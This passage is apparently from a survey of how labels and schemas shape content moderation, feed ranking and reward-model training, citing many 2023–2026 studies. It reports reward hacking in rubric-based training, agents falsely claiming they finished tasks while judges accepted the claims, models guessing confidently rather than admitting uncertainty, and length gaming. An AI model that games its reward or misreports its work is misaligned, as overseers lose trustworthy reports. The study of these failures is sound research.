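With a policy reader, a platform could cover the nurse's post without relabelling or retraining, by adding a rule against publishing a private person's whereabouts. But someone still has to think of the rule. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent meant to make this easier, which searches the web and drafts a policy from a short human description of the subject. In several areas, its drafts worked about as well as sections written by experts.

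The policy text also leaves gaps that the model fills from its earlier training, so the labels depend on the model as well as the policy. Majumdar and colleagues found that models flagged the most posts, far more than human annotators did, when they received only label names and descriptions. Detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number. When two models given the same policy disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of it. Two researchers who judged which model had made the better decision agreed only slightly more often than chance.

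A moderation system can use past decisions as its instructions instead of written rules. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that compares each new post with a library of earlier cases and labels it by a vote among the most similar ones. Moderators can change the policy by editing the library, without changing the model. The researchers tested this on 50,000 posts, including 10,000 whose labels had changed under a new policy. Majumdar and colleagues found that, with the best model, using examples was about as accurate as using written rules, but one open model took more than six times as long per post with examples.

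Fixed classifiers also remain in use alongside models that read the policy because they cost less to run. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to find relevant content and then has its reasoning model check only that content. If a platform used the same arrangement and the first classifier gave the nurse's post a low score, the new sentence about whereabouts would have no effect, because the model that reads the policy would never receive the post.

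### New categories in a feed

Platforms can also use categories to decide which posts people see first. Feeds usually rank posts by predicted clicks, likes and replies. A classifier for another quality lets a platform also rank posts with that quality higher or lower.

Jigsaw added classifiers to Perspective for qualities that help people talk across disagreements. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) defines four of these qualities. Curiosity, for example, means trying to clarify something or asking follow-up questions to understand a person or topic better, and reasoning means making specific or well-argued points without disrespect.

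Saltz, Jalan and Acosta tested three such qualities at Jigsaw in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness* (2024). They showed 460 American news readers ten comments on a political opinion article and ten on a restaurant guide. One group saw comments in the newspaper's own order. The other groups saw the comments that scored highest for curiosity, personal stories or constructiveness, which has almost the same definition as reasoning.

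For the political article, the average rating for informativeness was 2.13 in the newspaper's order, 2.65 when comments were ordered by curiosity and 2.69 when they were ordered by constructiveness. Trustworthiness rose from 1.89 to about 2.3 with either category. Ordering by personal stories made no significant difference. For the restaurant guide, ordering by curiosity did not make the comments more informative, and readers complained that people were asking questions instead of recommending restaurants. A category that improves one discussion may therefore be a poor objective for another.

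Constructive comments were usually longer, so the ranking also promoted length, which no one had labelled, and some readers found the longer comments exhausting. Jigsaw also valued respect, compassion and nuance and had tried classifiers for them, but it chose the three qualities in this study because their classifiers were the most accurate at the time.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested Jigsaw's classifiers on real feeds. A browser extension changed what 9,386 participants in the United States saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. One of the five new rankings moved posts up based on their average score for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another did the same but also moved posts down for insults, moral outrage and similar features.

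The combined ranking reduced a measure of hostility between supporters of the two main parties by 0.042 standard deviations. The ranking that only promoted good qualities had no statistically significant effect, although the difference between the two rankings was not significant either. Across all five rankings, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by 0.37 and 0.2 minutes. Participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly because of two rankings that did not use classifiers from Jigsaw, which helped to fund the two that did.

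Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a more specific category to test whether hostile political posts on X make people dislike the other party. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

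The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants. After three days with their normal feeds, some participants had hostile posts moved far down their feeds, which reduced their exposure by 91% compared with a control group. In a separate experiment, others saw 23% more of these posts. At the end, everyone rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

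| Change to the feed | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 points | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 points | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both effects are small, with intervals that come close to zero, but the effects go in opposite directions, as one would expect if the posts caused the change. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, though not in the survey afterwards. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time on the site, reposts or likes.

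The single label groups very different posts together. A post that supports violence might have only three of the eight features, and the ranking would then leave it where it was. However, the researchers had kept the separate scores, so they could look for the features that mattered most. Seeing more posts with partisan animosity, opposition to cooperation or biased treatment of facts predicted colder feelings by the end.

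In these experiments, the designers rather than the users chose the new objective. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a different design by Kolluri and colleagues, in which people rerank their own feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

### Reasons in the European Union's database

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions. As *Automated Transparency* (2024) describes, Article 24(5) also requires them to send these explanations, called statements of reasons, to a public database run by the European Commission. By late 2023, eight large social media platforms had submitted 353 million statements, about 24% of the total according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023).

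The database uses a common list of categories for all platforms, in addition to each platform's own rules. When a moderator removes a post under a platform's harassment rule, the platform has to choose which of the database's categories to report. Platforms often choose a catch-all, possibly because they do not want to give details or because no other category fits.

*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) examined the second possibility by using language models to match platforms' published terms to the database's categories. Some of the more detailed options within the residual category overlap with the named categories, so a platform can often justify either choice. The categories also fit some types of service better than others, although all have the same duty to report. The study concludes that the schema's design may be partly responsible for the catch-all reports. However, the automatic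 matching agreed only modestly with a single human annotator, and the study examined platforms' rules rather than their decisions, so it does not establish how much of the problem comes from the schema.

The published categories overlap, which affects counts of the statements filed under them. Suppose two platforms each remove 100 posts for the same offence. If one reports them all under the named category and the other puts 60 in the residual category, the second will appear to have removed only 40 for that offence.

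*Record Sufficiency* (2026) examined the form, which has 35 attributes. Every published statement identifies the platform and whether the decision was automated. But the database has to exclude personal data, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare a stated reason with the original post. A classifier trained on these records would therefore partly learn how platforms fill in the form, much as a model trained on long COVID codes would learn how doctors used them.

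### The case for a fixed list

Fixed categories help the people whose posts a platform removes. If a notice gives "harassment" as the reason, the user can read the definition and argue that the post does not meet it, and the moderator who hears the appeal can apply the same definition. Auditors can count how often each category appears and check whether similar posts received the same label. They can compare companies only if the companies use the same list. AILuminate, for instance, tests every chatbot on the same 12 categories, using more than 24,000 prompts in each language, half of them private.

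A classifier trained on a fixed list of categories may be more accurate when developers have enough labeled examples. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slower and more expensive to run.

Models that read a written policy can give a more detailed explanation than a category name, and Nemotron's developers recommend its written reasoning for audits. But OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material that does not reflect the developer's policy. When a user appeals a verdict, someone needs to check the post against the policy itself, even if the model's explanation sounds convincing.

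The advantages of a fixed list depend on stable scores as well as stable names. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its 13 categories and tells developers they may need to recalibrate policies that rely on the scores. If an upgrade lowers the score of a typical insult from 0.7 to 0.6, a platform with a threshold of 0.65 will stop acting on it, even though the category and the platform's policy haven't changed. Platforms that want consistent decisions therefore need to test each new version on the same set of posts.

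A platform can also keep a short public list of categories for notices, appeals and statistics, and put the detailed rules in a text that a language model reads. It could then add the rule about a nurse's route home without creating a new public category, but it could count the posts that broke this rule only if it recorded which rule each post had broken.

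## Training experiments that change the form of reward and preference data

Developers who collect feedback on language models choose what the labels are about and also their form. They can ask annotators for one verdict on a whole reply, a rating for each of several qualities, marks on individual sentences or steps, or answers to a checklist. The same text gets a different reward under each form. Several research groups have trained models on more than one form and compared the results. These comparisons test the claim about omitted attributes more directly than an audit of a deployed system can.

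### One verdict on the whole reply

When annotators only choose between two replies, the reward for a quality depends on how often they notice it and how much they care about it.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used a regression to estimate how much each of ten kinds of error lowered people's overall ratings of language model outputs. One group of crowdworkers rated outputs from several models from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked the same outputs for errors such as repetition, factual mistakes and refusing a reasonable request. Refusals, which are obvious at a glance, lowered the ratings most. Factual errors, which take work to check, and statements that misrepresented the user's own text had much smaller effects.

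Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, and more of them when replies were assertive. They instructed models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, then compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful marks. The crowdworkers had been asked to mark factual errors specifically, so giving accuracy its own box on the form does not help much if the annotator doesn't check the facts. Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assertive.

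Later work found a similar weakness with stronger models. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) planted one to three factual errors in one of two long answers and asked three people to compare them. About 18% of the labels were ties, and 77% of the rest favoured the more accurate answer. A reward model fitted to the labels that weren't ties would score the accurate answer about 1.2 points higher. An inaccurate answer could still score higher if annotators' preference for its style added more than 1.2 points.

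Some recent forms still ask for a single verdict but tell annotators how to reach it. The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) treat invented quotations, references and statistics as critical errors that usually outweigh a reply's good qualities. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators see a reference answer and consider length, fluency and politeness only to break ties. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from annotators who could search the web but not use language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people produced better labels with a language model's help than without it, particularly on objective questions such as fact-checking.

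Such instructions can give accuracy more weight in the verdict, but they do not let a developer change that weight later, because the label still combines accuracy with everything else.

### Separate attributes

When a reply has both strengths and weaknesses, annotators tend to judge it by whichever quality stands out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) therefore advises asking about specific qualities separately. An early dataset of this kind, *HelpSteer* (2023), has separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model learns to predict these ratings by minimising squared error, and the developer combines the predictions into a reward. By giving verbosity a negative weight, the developer can penalise long-winded replies even if annotators found them helpful.

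A separate rating adds information only if it varies independently of the others. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the next dataset in the series, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence and 0.06 with verbosity. The correctness rating therefore almost repeats the helpfulness rating, while the verbosity rating records something that helpfulness leaves out. Some of the overlap may come from annotators' general impressions. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators rated a reply as less factual when it was shown with the wrong question, although their instructions were to judge facts independently of the question.

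*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) then compared ratings with preferences on the same replies. Annotators rated two replies on all five attributes, chose the better one, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and gave a reason. The researchers trained versions of one language model on different parts of these annotations and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers.

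| Labels used in training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Which reply is better | 91.5 |
| Which reply is better, with strength as a multiplier | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then preferences with strength | 93.7 |
| Written reasons followed by the choice | 88.1 |

With strength as a multiplier, a "much better" label counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. If the model gives the chosen reply a 73% chance of winning, the loss is 0.31 for a slight preference and 0.94 for a strong one. Wang and colleagues also tried using strength as a margin, which pushes the two replies' scores further apart when one is much better, and the result was 91.5, the same as without strength. The theorem on ordinal data suggests that recording how strongly people prefer a reply could help a lot, but here the benefit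 depended on how the loss used the label. With about 3,000 test items, differences of half a point may be due to chance.

Ratings and preferences each captured information that the other missed. Annotators consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the five-point scale gave the same rating to replies that people could tell apart. Combining the two labels worked best, and a further adjustment raised the benchmark score to 94.1, the highest at the time. Written reasons did not help, at least in this format. A model trained to write only the choice scored 90.0, while one that wrote the reason first scored 88.1.

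RewardBench measures only whether a model picks the better reply. It cannot show the main advantage of separate attributes, which is that developers can reward or penalise each one differently. It also does not test what happens when another model optimises against the scores.

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network with two outputs: a single score fitted to preferences and a set of attribute scores fitted to the *HelpSteer2* ratings. The two outputs share the network's internal representation of a reply, and training minimises the sum of their losses. The researchers then optimised a language model against the resulting reward, using prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. They scored the results with a larger reward model trained on much more preference data.

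Reward models trained without the attribute ratings were unreliable. With one, judged quality rose during reinforcement learning but fell when the researchers selected the highest-scoring of many candidate replies. With another, the reverse happened. The jointly trained model did better than all of them in both tests. Its single score worked about as well as an average of all its outputs, so the attribute ratings helped mainly by changing what the network represented. Averaging two separately trained models gave mixed results because the weaker attribute model made the combination worse.

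Preference data are more plentiful than attribute ratings, and training on both also improved the attribute scores, enough for a model with 7 billion parameters to beat an earlier one with 70 billion. However, the judge in the optimisation tests was itself a reward model, so the results show resistance to one kind of exploitation but do not show that people would prefer the replies.

Attributes can also be specific faults. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model that generates video of what would happen if a robot made certain movements. Annotators marked defects in the robot, the objects and the interaction between them, and a reward model learned to predict each mark. A video's reward falls as the predicted probability of a defect rises. Before this change in reward, objects in the videos often rose with a gripper that had missed them.

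On 160 test cases with altered movements, human judges found interaction defects in 48.12% of videos (77 cases) before this training and 6.25% (10 cases) afterwards. Object defects fell from 31.88% to 3.12%. The training also exposed the model to a wider range of movements, so the new labels may not account for all of the improvement. A general score for video quality hardly changed, from 72.84 to 72.51, but Li and colleagues calculated it on recorded movements, where fewer grasps fail.

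### Marked spans

An accuracy rating for a whole answer does not show which sentence is false. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), annotators checked long answers to questions against source texts. They marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases and factually wrong or unverifiable sentences, and noted whether the whole answer left out information.

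Three reward models learned to predict these marks. During training, the language model received +1 or −1 for the relevance of each phrase (weighted 0.3) and the accuracy of each sentence (weighted 0.5), plus a completeness score at the end (weighted 0.3). The penalty for a false sentence in an otherwise good answer therefore applied to that sentence, whereas a single preference score would have applied to the whole answer.

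In human evaluation, the span-trained model made fewer errors of fact and relevance than a model trained on ordinary preferences from the same annotators, and its answers were more complete. Preference training had increased irrelevance and repetition. When people compared the two models' answers overall, they preferred the span-trained model in 30.5% of cases and the preference-trained model in 24.5%, and the rest were ties. The advantage is small, but overall preference was the measure that the preference-trained model had learned from.

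Wu and colleagues then removed one reward at a time, which is close to a direct test of what happens when a schema omits an attribute. The relevance and accuracy columns below show the share of phrases or sentences that the reward models classified as error-free. Completeness is an average score with no fixed scale.

| Rewards used in training | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness | Average length |
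|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| All except relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| All except accuracy | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| All except completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without a relevance reward, the model copied large amounts of the source text, and relevance fell to half its starting level. Without an accuracy reward, it gave short, direct answers that were often invented, and accuracy fell below its starting level. Completeness rose slightly even without its own reward, perhaps because the accuracy reward encouraged the model to draw on its sources.

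An omitted attribute can therefore get worse or better, depending on how it relates to the rewarded ones, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's effort model predicts. The reward models that produced the scores were only 70% to 78% accurate on their own tasks, but removing relevance and accuracy had large effects, and the changes were visible in the text.

Wu and colleagues used a model that is very small by today's standards. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues tried span-level feedback on a later model with 8 billion parameters. Annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list. The model then rewrote its reply, fixing one disliked passage at a time, and the researchers treated each version as preferred to the one before it.

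Based on human judgments, the model trained on these revisions had an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for one trained on ordinary preferences. That gap corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. Training on only the original and the final rewrite gave 1612, so most of the gain came from having a revised reply to learn from. The further gain from including the intermediate steps was not statistically significant. The spans mattered because they marked what the model should rewrite, so a schema can influence training through new examples as well as through a score.

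Annotators almost never agreed on the exact passages to highlight. CH-Wang and colleagues treat the disagreement as a range of reasonable opinions, since annotators did not have to mark every fault. But an unmarked passage is therefore ambiguous, because it may be good or the annotator may have passed over it.

### Outcome marks and step marks

Outcome labels give a model zero reward until the last word of its answer, while process labels reward it at the end of each step (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*).

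Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and writing 1/4. The reasoning is invalid, but the answer is right, so an outcome mark gives it the same 1 as a correct solution. The same method fails on 12/24, where crossing out the twos gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. Outcome marks therefore reinforce bad reasoning on problems where it happens to work and discourage it only where it leads to a wrong answer.

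In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured wrong answers and faulty reasoning on school mathematics problems. Training on final answers alone led to about as few wrong answers as training on steps, and it needed fewer labels. Correct reasoning, however, required step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Their best results cut the share of wrong answers from 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of correct-answer solutions with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

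A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used reward models to pick the best of many solutions to harder, competition-style problems. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on outcomes, so step labels could improve the answers as well as the reasoning.

More recent work has applied process labels outside mathematics. The voice agent described earlier learned much faster once it received a small reward for successful database operations. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) uses a collection of texts to assign a reward to each sentence of a factual answer, and combines these with a reward for the final answer.

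In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to robots that assemble toys over several minutes. Their reward model estimates how much of a task is complete. In a nine-part task, a robot that has finished six parts and half of the seventh scores 6.5/9. If it then drops the screw it was inserting, its score returns to 6/9.

In one experiment, all 12 newly collected runs on each task succeeded, so outcome labels could not distinguish good runs from bad ones. Cao and colleagues trained the robot to imitate the runs, giving more weight to movements that advanced the task. It then succeeded in 9 of 12 trials on a model aeroplane and 8 of 12 on a toy car, compared with 6 and 5 after imitating all movements equally. Chance could explain a difference of three trials per task, though both tasks improved.

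Process labels also impose restrictions. The progress score follows a fixed order of parts, so reaching for the drill earns nothing until the screw is in. This prevents a robot from earning credit for the wrong work, but a robot that found a better order would also earn nothing for it.

An outcome label can include a requirement about process. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,019 runs by agents that operate websites and computer programs. A run counted as a failure if the agent gave the right answer without obtaining or checking it on the computer, for example by recalling a correct price from memory. The outcome label is still a single mark for the whole run, but annotators had to read every screenshot and action to assign it. Successful runs also received marks of 0, 0.5 or 1 for efficiency and for how well the actions matched the user's intent.

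Language models that judge such runs often miss this kind of failure. Sun and colleagues tested 27 of these judges, and the best was less than 70% accurate on the 284 hardest runs. The judges typically erred by accepting an agent's false claim that it had completed a task. Training on such a judge's labels would reward agents for saying they had succeeded, even when they hadn't.

### Marking without an "I don't know"

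Outcome scores are usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has probability p of being right, it earns p on average by answering and 0 by saying "I don't know". Training on this score therefore favours guessing over admitting uncertainty whenever a guess has any chance of being right.

Lowering the mark for a wrong answer changes this, provided that abstaining still earns 0. Suppose a developer wants the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and sets the penalty for an error at t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then

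p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. At 90%, it would expect to gain 0.6. With a threshold of 50%, the penalty is 1.

The schema needs both the penalty and the extra category. If it labels every reply right or wrong, an expected score of 4p − 3 favours the same answers as a score of p, and a model that admits ignorance gets the full penalty for a wrong answer.

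In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of language models reward guessing in this way, which helps explain why models confidently state falsehoods. They propose stating the threshold and penalty in each question's instructions, so that a model can answer more cautiously in some settings than in others.

Another approach, used by Damani, Puri and colleagues in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), is to have the model state its confidence q along with its answer. The reward was the usual 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. A model that is right 60% of the time and says so earns 0.6 − 0.24, or 0.36, on average. If it states a confidence of 1, it earns 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. The expected reward is highest when q equals p, the true probability that the answer is right. That reward is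 p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues found that this training made stated confidence much more reliable without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong training made stated confidence less reliable.

A form may also give annotators no way to express doubt. *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave annotators no option to call two replies equally good, so that they would look harder for differences. They disagreed about many pairs, and Wang and colleagues discarded the 22% whose average preference rounded to zero and another 10% on which opinions were too far apart. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), on correcting grammar, used three language models as annotators and kept only their unanimous choices. When human judges agreed with each other, they matched 77.4% of the unanimous choices and 57.9% of the split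 ones. Discarding doubtful pairs makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves the reward model with no examples of replies that are about equally good.

A reward model can be trained on ties as well as preferences. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses pass/fail labels for single qualities of generated videos, such as whether the motion is physically plausible. It pairs passing videos with failing ones, as usual, but also with each other as ties. The loss for a tie is the average of the losses for the two possible winners. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the two videos have equal scores, and rises to 1.13 when the scores differ by 2.

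Treating two acceptable videos as a tie pulls the scores of all acceptable videos together, so tricks that would otherwise produce unusually high scores increase a video generator's reward less. The reward model also learns, by design, to ignore differences among acceptable videos. Lian and colleagues did not treat two failing videos as a tie, since one may be much worse than the other.

### Rubrics

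For some medical tests, doctors write a rubric for each question. For training, language models usually mark the criteria and often also write them from good reference answers, which is cheaper. Criteria can have positive weights, for features a reply should have, or negative weights, for features it should avoid. A common formula is

reward = (weights of wanted features present + weights of unwanted features absent) / (sum of all weights)

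where negative weights count by their size. Suppose a rubric for Mei Davis's conversation gives 5 points for stating both sums, 3 for asking before issuing the refund and −2 for blaming the customer. An agent that states the sums and blames nobody but issues the refund without asking scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. Asking first would raise the score to 1. A developer who wanted kindness could add it as a fourth criterion, without collecting any new human labels.

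Rubrics have improved models on tasks that no program can check. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, trained a model on criteria drawn from each user's instructions. It gained 4 and 6 points on two tests of following instructions and 3 points on a general test of how often judges prefer its replies. None of the other methods they tried improved results on every test.

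Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined what such gains consist of in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A weak language model marked its answers against the criteria in one version, and a strong one did so in another. Three leading models then checked the marks.

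The weak marker was easy to exploit. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the marker's newly accepted criteria that all three checkers rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak marker, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. A typical mistake by the weak marker was to accept a reply that met only half of a two-part criterion. On a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors, the model trained with the weak marker peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong marker was still improving at the end.

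A stronger marker did not make up for what the rubrics left out. Mahmoud and colleagues used the three leading models to compare replies from before and after training with the strong marker. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
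| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting. Less than 9% was for avoiding faults or for statements that the marker had to verify. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. After training, the model met 42.5% of the first kind of criterion, up from 27.6%, and slightly fewer of the second kind. Its replies grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

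This looks like the result Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved, in which optimising some attributes lowers the others, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the table. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model with the missing criteria added, so they could not show that the omissions caused the decline. They ran each training set-up once, and all the judges were language models, which may dislike long medical answers more than patients or doctors would. The span experiment is better evidence of cause, because Wu and colleagues removed a reward and the corresponding quality fell.

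Several newer methods change the rubric before or during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step. This makes it harder for a model to learn one marker's weaknesses, but it cannot introduce a quality that the full rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training, so both can add criteria that the first draft missed.

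### What each form costs

More detailed labels do not necessarily take longer to produce. Wu and colleagues found that annotators took about six minutes per question whether they marked spans or compared answers. CH-Wang and colleagues recorded 419 seconds for an ordinary comparison of two long replies and 455 seconds, 9% more, when annotators also highlighted passages and gave reasons. Reading two long replies carefully enough to choose between them already takes most of the time.

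The number of judgements also depends on the form. Rating nine replies to one prompt takes nine judgements, while comparing every pair takes 36. Some forms require much more reading per judgement. The labels for *OSReward* took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per run, because three people read each run in full and senior reviewers settled disagreements.

Simpler questions can make annotators more consistent. In a study by Lian and colleagues, five people labelling the same videos agreed 77.3% of the time when they passed or failed one video on one quality, and 54.7% of the time when they compared two videos. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.49 for the pass/fail labels and 0.35 for the comparisons.

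Cao and colleagues tested four ways of labelling a robot's progress, using 100 recorded runs and 12 annotators. Two other people reviewed each annotation and accepted it if it followed the instructions and needed no revision.

| What annotators recorded | Share accepted | Minutes of work per minute of video |
|---|---|---|
| A progress score | 0.76 | 2.6 |
| Periods of poor execution | 0.90 | 1.4 |
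| The end of each subtask | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| The end of each subtask and periods of poor execution | 0.90 | 1.5 |

Annotating a five-minute run takes 13 minutes when annotators score progress directly and 7.5 minutes when they use the combined form. With the combined form, they mark when each part ends and when the robot fumbles or drops something, and a program calculates the progress curve from those marks. Acceptance measures whether annotators followed the instructions, which differed between the forms. A higher acceptance figure therefore does not prove that the labels are more accurate.

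Separate evidence suggests that the combined labels are useful. Cao and colleagues retrained an existing reward model, RoboMeter, on the calculated curves. On the aeroplane task, the retrained model scored a well-executed moment above a poorly executed one 84% of the time, compared with 64% after training on its original targets. On the car task, the figures were 87% and 76%.

Marking only the end of each subtask took the least annotation time and had the highest acceptance. On a run without mistakes, it produces the same progress curve as the combined form. But a robot that drops a screw and picks it up again gets the same labels as one that inserts it slowly, so a reward based on these labels cannot penalise the drop. Recording the drop takes about 24 extra seconds per minute of video.

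## What models learn that no label names

Training can affect attributes that the annotation schema omits. A robot that drops a screw can earn the same label as one that inserts it slowly, but if dropped screws often lead to unfinished toys, rewarding finished toys also favours a steady grip and might make drops rarer. Experiments on language models show that such side effects can be large and are often hard for developers to predict.

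### Attributes that rise with the reward

Suppose customer-service agents like the one Mei Davis dealt with are kind in 40% of their conversations and complete returns more often in those conversations. One training update on the database check makes completed returns 1.2 times as common and failures 0.8 times as common.

| Conversation | Share before the update | Share after the update |
|---|---|---|
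| Return completed, agent kind | 30% | 36% |
| Return completed, agent abrupt | 20% | 24% |
| Return failed, agent kind | 10% | 8% |
| Return failed, agent abrupt | 40% | 32% |

Kind and abrupt returns have the same label, so both become more common by the same factor. Kindness still rises from 40% to 44%.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a general formula for such changes:

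change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s is how much of the trait a reply has, ω is the factor by which the update multiplies that reply's probability, and Cov is their covariance. The covariance is positive when replies with more of the trait gain more probability, and in the table it is 0.04. Biologists call this formula the Price equation and use it to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Selection can change traits that nobody chose. When the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, their descendants also developed floppy ears and spotted coats.

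Answer length is the best-known example in preference training of something models learn that no label names. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied RLHF in three settings and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. When they trained models on a reward that depended only on length, they reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had made over the starting models.

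The tests can favour length too, which is part of the explanation. The common test AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that instructing one model to be concise or verbose moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. They fitted a regression to the judging model's choices to estimate each model's win rate if its answers were as long as the baseline's. This adjustment narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the correlation between the test's ranking of models and a ranking based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98, so it removed more bias than useful information.

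Length may influence annotators directly, so preference data does not strictly omit it. Length is also unusually easy to correct for, because a program can count the words in any answer without new labels. However, a developer who suspected that training had changed how kind a model's answers are would first need a way to measure kindness.

Soubki and colleagues tested their formula on an attribute that the reward did not depend on. They gave a small language model multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and rewarded only correct answers. In different training runs, the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. They then gave each trained model 512 questions with wrong hints, and changed the hint to see whether the answer changed with it.

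Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained with less accurate hints, or none, ignored them. The reward rule was the same in every run, and a model that worked out every sum would have received full reward in all of them. But a model that cannot do a sum is right 25% of the time if it guesses among four options, and 50% of the time if it follows a hint that is right half the time. The training questions therefore determined whether deferring to hints increased a model's reward, even though the schema had no category for deference.

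The formula closely matched the measured changes. But it compares the model's probabilities before and after an update, so it explains a change only after it has happened. The experiment also used only one small model and one kind of question.

Developers may be able to forecast some unlabelled behaviours. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how common a behaviour will become during reinforcement learning from its initial frequency and its reward advantage. If a fraction π of attempts show the behaviour, and their rewards are g standard deviations above those of the alternatives, the log-odds of the behaviour grow at a rate proportional to g · π(1 − π). With the same advantage, the log-odds of a behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts initially grow about 25 times more slowly than those of one that appears in half of them. Combining frequency and advantage gave better predictions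 than frequency alone. However, developers can only use this method on an unlabelled behaviour if they think of the behaviour and count how often it occurs before training.

### Labels that fit several objectives

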